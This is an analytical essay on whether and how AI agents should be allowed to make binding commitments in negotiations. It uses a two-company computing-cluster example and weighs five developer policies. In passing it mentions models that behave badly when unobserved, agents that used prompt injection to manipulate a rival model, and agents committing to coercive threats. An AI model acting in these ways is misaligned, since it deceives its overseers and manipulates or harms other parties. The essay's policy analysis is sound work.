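Safety researchers want better ways to verify what a model will do. If an auditor could confirm that an agent keeps its promises even when breaking them would benefit it, a similar audit could confirm that it carries out its threats even when doing so hurts it. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation involving AI, warns more generally that the abilities an agent needs to honour a mutually beneficial agreement could also let it commit to coercive threats.

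This makes it difficult to delay agents' ability to make binding commitments until they bargain wisely. Developers need verification to catch models that behave badly when nobody is watching, and few people would want to postpone that. But each improvement in verification also makes agents' commitments more credible, whether or not the agents have learned anything about bargaining. However, agents that can check each other's commitments quickly are less likely to make incompatible ones.

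Who does the checking may matter. An independent auditor could certify that Alice honours contracts both sides have signed, but refuse to certify how firmly she will stick to a demand. Alice could then prove that she will return hours she has borrowed, but not that she would leave the cluster idle rather than accept fewer than 95. This would stop working if rivals could inspect each other's models directly. An auditor who refused to certify toughness might also lose customers to one who agreed to.

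### Favouring cooperative commitments

Researchers who worry about dual use often recommend differential development. In *Differential Progress in Cooperative AI*, a seminar for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Clifton and Martin (2022) argued that the Foundation should focus on skills that reliably make people better off and avoid dangerously dual-use ones. The Foundation, which has a $15 million commitment from the funder Macroscopic Ventures, similarly says it wants research to advance cooperative capabilities faster than capabilities that also help agents deceive, manipulate or disempower others.

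The Cooperative AI Foundation's call for proposals, *Research Grants 2025* (2025), listed understanding and evaluating cooperation-relevant capabilities as one of two especially high priorities. The Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities* calls for research on how to define and measure these capabilities, how they arise in training, what happens when agents differ in ability, and to what extent the beneficial ones can be developed ahead of the others. The Foundation treats that last question as open, and developers would need an answer before relying on this approach. According to its list of grants, the Foundation has also given Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University 639,830 Swedish kronor to develop ways to measure AI systems' coercive capabilities.

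The general ability to commit is hard to classify under differential development, but particular commitment devices are easier. A system that enforces only contracts signed by both sides favours cooperation more clearly than one that enforces whatever an agent announces. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a 2026 call for proposals issued jointly with Google DeepMind and three other funders, offers grants of up to $1 million. One of the papers that inspired it, from the British government research agency ARIA, argues for infrastructure that would let agents make contracts securely, on a large scale and without intermediaries.

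The Center on Long-Term Risk has narrower plans to support what it calls "differential progress on cooperative commitments". It wants to explain to technical staff at AI companies how they might accidentally rule out SPIs, and it may write a checklist of warning signs. It also suggests that companies include good material about SPIs in their training data. For now it isn't asking for expensive or far-reaching changes to training, and it thinks the broad dynamics of commitment races are hard to influence reliably. Neither organisation says when developers should let agents bind themselves.

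### Five policies for one negotiation

Developers have several options, and Alice and Bob's cluster gives a rough idea of the losses each would cause. Suppose the two companies will share the cluster for 50 weeks. Their agents divide the hours and can also lend hours to each other. About ten times a week, one company has an urgent job for which an extra hour is worth 3 points, while the other would lose about 1 point by giving up an hour now. If the borrower later returns an hour, the lender breaks even and the borrower ends up 2 points ahead.

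Loans therefore add about 20 points a week to the 110 that the two companies together gain from the Nash solution, for a total of 130. The agents might lend to each other without a guarantee, since each will want help again next week, but suppose they lend only if the borrower can make a binding promise. If both agents lock in incompatible demands for the full 50 weeks, the companies lose 6,500 points.

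| Policy | View it follows from | Loss from missed loans | Most that one clash could cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Withhold strong commitment devices until agents pass tests of bargaining judgment | Understanding should come first | 500 if testing takes 25 weeks | Nothing before the tests, 3,250 afterwards |
| Allow only small, expiring or reversible commitments, and widen the limits with experience | Commitment should come early | None | 130 with a one-week limit |
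| Allow multilateral devices, such as contracts, before unilateral ones | The kind of commitment matters most | None | No locked-in clash, but 130 for each week without a deal |
| Require human approval for irreversible commitments | Understanding should come first, but people can supply it | None if loans don't need approval | 6,500 if both companies approve incompatible demands |
| Speed up work on bargaining and SPIs without restricting anything | Capable agents will manage the order, perhaps with help | None | 6,500 unless the work succeeds in time |

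#### Testing agents first

Waiting 25 weeks loses 500 points in loans. A clash at the very start would lose 6,500, so even if testing prevented every clash, it would be worthwhile only if untested agents had at least about an 8% chance of clashing (500 divided by 6,500). At 5%, the wait would lose more than testing could save. But if a clash also did 50,000 points of damage to other people, making one just one percentage point less likely would justify the wait. This policy therefore makes more sense for agents that could do serious harm than for agents that only divide up computing time.

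The policy assumes that a test can identify wise bargainers, but which agents pass may depend on how developers score it. Vaccaro and colleagues ran a competition in which 278 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents, which then took part in about 180,000 negotiations. The researchers used a language model to rate how warm and how dominant each agent's instructions were. When agents reached a deal, dominant ones tended to gain more and warm ones earned fewer points. But dominant agents also failed to reach a deal more often, and warm agents did better once the researchers counted failed negotiations. A developer who scored only completed deals might give commitment devices to the agents most likely to end up without one.

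Some agents also used tactics that a test of judgment shouldn't reward, such as prompt injection (hiding instructions in a message to manipulate the other side's model). The Cooperative AI Foundation distinguishes what a system can do from what it tends to do, and a test would need to cover both. If Alice can predict exactly what Bob will accept, she knows enough to avoid a clash, but she could also use that knowledge to demand as much as possible.

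Even a good test might delay useful commitments. The Center on Long-Term Risk worries that its own efforts to stop AIs from ruling out SPIs could have this effect. For example, an agent that had to pass a test before making any strong commitment might adopt a surrogate goal too late for it to work. Developers could exempt such commitments, but only if they could recognise them.

#### Starting with small commitments

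Some companies already limit what their agents can commit to. Amazon's cloud business, for example, has added budget and time limits to its payment system for agents. If Alice and Bob can bind themselves for only a week, a clash means a loss of 130 points instead of 6,500, and they can still lend each other an hour if the borrower returns it within the week.

This policy assumes that small commitments won't add up to large ones. Alice could get around a limit on size by making 70 separate commitments of one hour each, so the limit has to apply to the total. A time limit is harder to enforce, because if Alice makes the same demand every Monday, Bob may start to treat it as permanent.

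Developers also need evidence before they widen the limits. To be 95% confident that fewer than one negotiation in 100 ends in a clash, they would need to see about 300 in a row without a clash. At one negotiation a week, Alice and Bob would take almost six years to provide that evidence, though a company with thousands of agents could collect it in a day. Even then, agents that behave well when the stakes are small might not do so when the stakes are large.

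Competition may widen the limits sooner than the evidence justifies, since customers might prefer agents that can make bigger deals. Developers already seem less hesitant about letting agents spend. In late 2025, according to Grigera Naón, the median wallet made its first payment 73 days after someone first put money in it. By the third quarter of 2026, the gap was 18 minutes, though better tools could explain much of that change.

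#### Allowing contracts first

If developers allow only contracts, Alice can't lock in a demand for 71.4 hours unless Bob signs. The agents can still make binding promises about loans. In experiments, contracts greatly improved cooperation between language models.

But developers may struggle to separate contracts from unilateral commitments. Schelling's buyer made an ordinary agreement with a third party to put pressure on the seller. Alice could do the same by agreeing to pay another company 100 points in any week when she accepts fewer than 71 hours. Accepting 60 hours would then leave her 40 points worse off than no deal, so she would hold out.

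Developers could ban contracts in which the penalty depends on a deal with somebody else, but this would rule out some normal business terms. For instance, when a supplier guarantees one customer its lowest price, offering anyone else a discount becomes more expensive.

Requiring consent also doesn't protect people outside the contract. For example, Alice and Bob could agree never to rent their spare hours to a competitor. Consent rules keep either of them from locking in commitments that clash, but they can still fail to agree, losing 130 points a week. The company least able to wait will probably give in.

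#### Asking a human

Human approval suits the main decision about the cluster, because staff have to review only one agreement a year, but it doesn't suit small payments. Approving each of the 138 million payments on Base for ten seconds would have taken more than 380,000 hours. So this policy depends on a workable line between reversible and irreversible commitments. A one-hour loan is clearly reversible and a demand that lasts all year is clearly irreversible, but some cases are harder to classify. For example, Alice's company can undo a change to her instructions, but by then Bob may already have signed a worse deal because of it.

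The policy also assumes that the staff know better than the agent. They might see that a demand for 95 hours would ruin a useful relationship, but they might also approve it because they want the hours, or fail to notice that the other company has a different but reasonable idea of what is fair. Approval also takes time, so if Alice's company needs two days to approve a commitment and Bob's needs an hour, Bob can bind himself first.

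An AI may sometimes have nobody to ask, as in the Center on Long-Term Risk's example of a ban on changing an AI's values without human approval. The Center thinks its proposed exception for surrogate goals would add very little risk of misalignment. But the AI would have to judge for itself whether the exception applied, and some developers may not want to trust it with that judgment.

#### Relying on research

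The last policy loses no loans and doesn't put cautious developers at a disadvantage, but it relies on agents learning enough before they need the knowledge. *Cooperative AI*, a post by a member of the Cooperative AI Foundation's staff, supports part of the reasoning behind this policy. It argues that skills such as commitment are developing outside the field anyway, so the field should study them and encourage beneficial uses. One reader suggested a "peaceful bargaining curriculum" for training AIs, but was unsure whether its exercises should assume that safe commitment devices are available.

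Such a curriculum could teach Alice and Bob to insist only on the hours each would get under both ideas of fairness. But each could still do better by demanding more before the other commits, and this policy doesn't prevent that.

If Alice and Bob clashed, SPIs would help Alice much more than Bob. DiGiovanni and colleagues' theorem guarantees each agent the least it could get in any efficient outcome. For Alice this is 60 points a week, because Bob can use at most 40 of the 100 hours and giving her fewer than 60 would waste some. For Bob it is zero, because giving Alice all 100 hours is also efficient. They might do better if they happened to propose the same improvement, but Bob's company couldn't rely on that.

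The research might also come too late. The Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges that conflicts could break out before anyone has put SPIs in place. By default, it also plans to keep its benchmark of AIs' ability to do this research private, because companies that used it for training might advance conceptual reasoning more generally. Meanwhile, companies will keep expanding what agents can commit to, at a pace that depends mostly on what their customers want.
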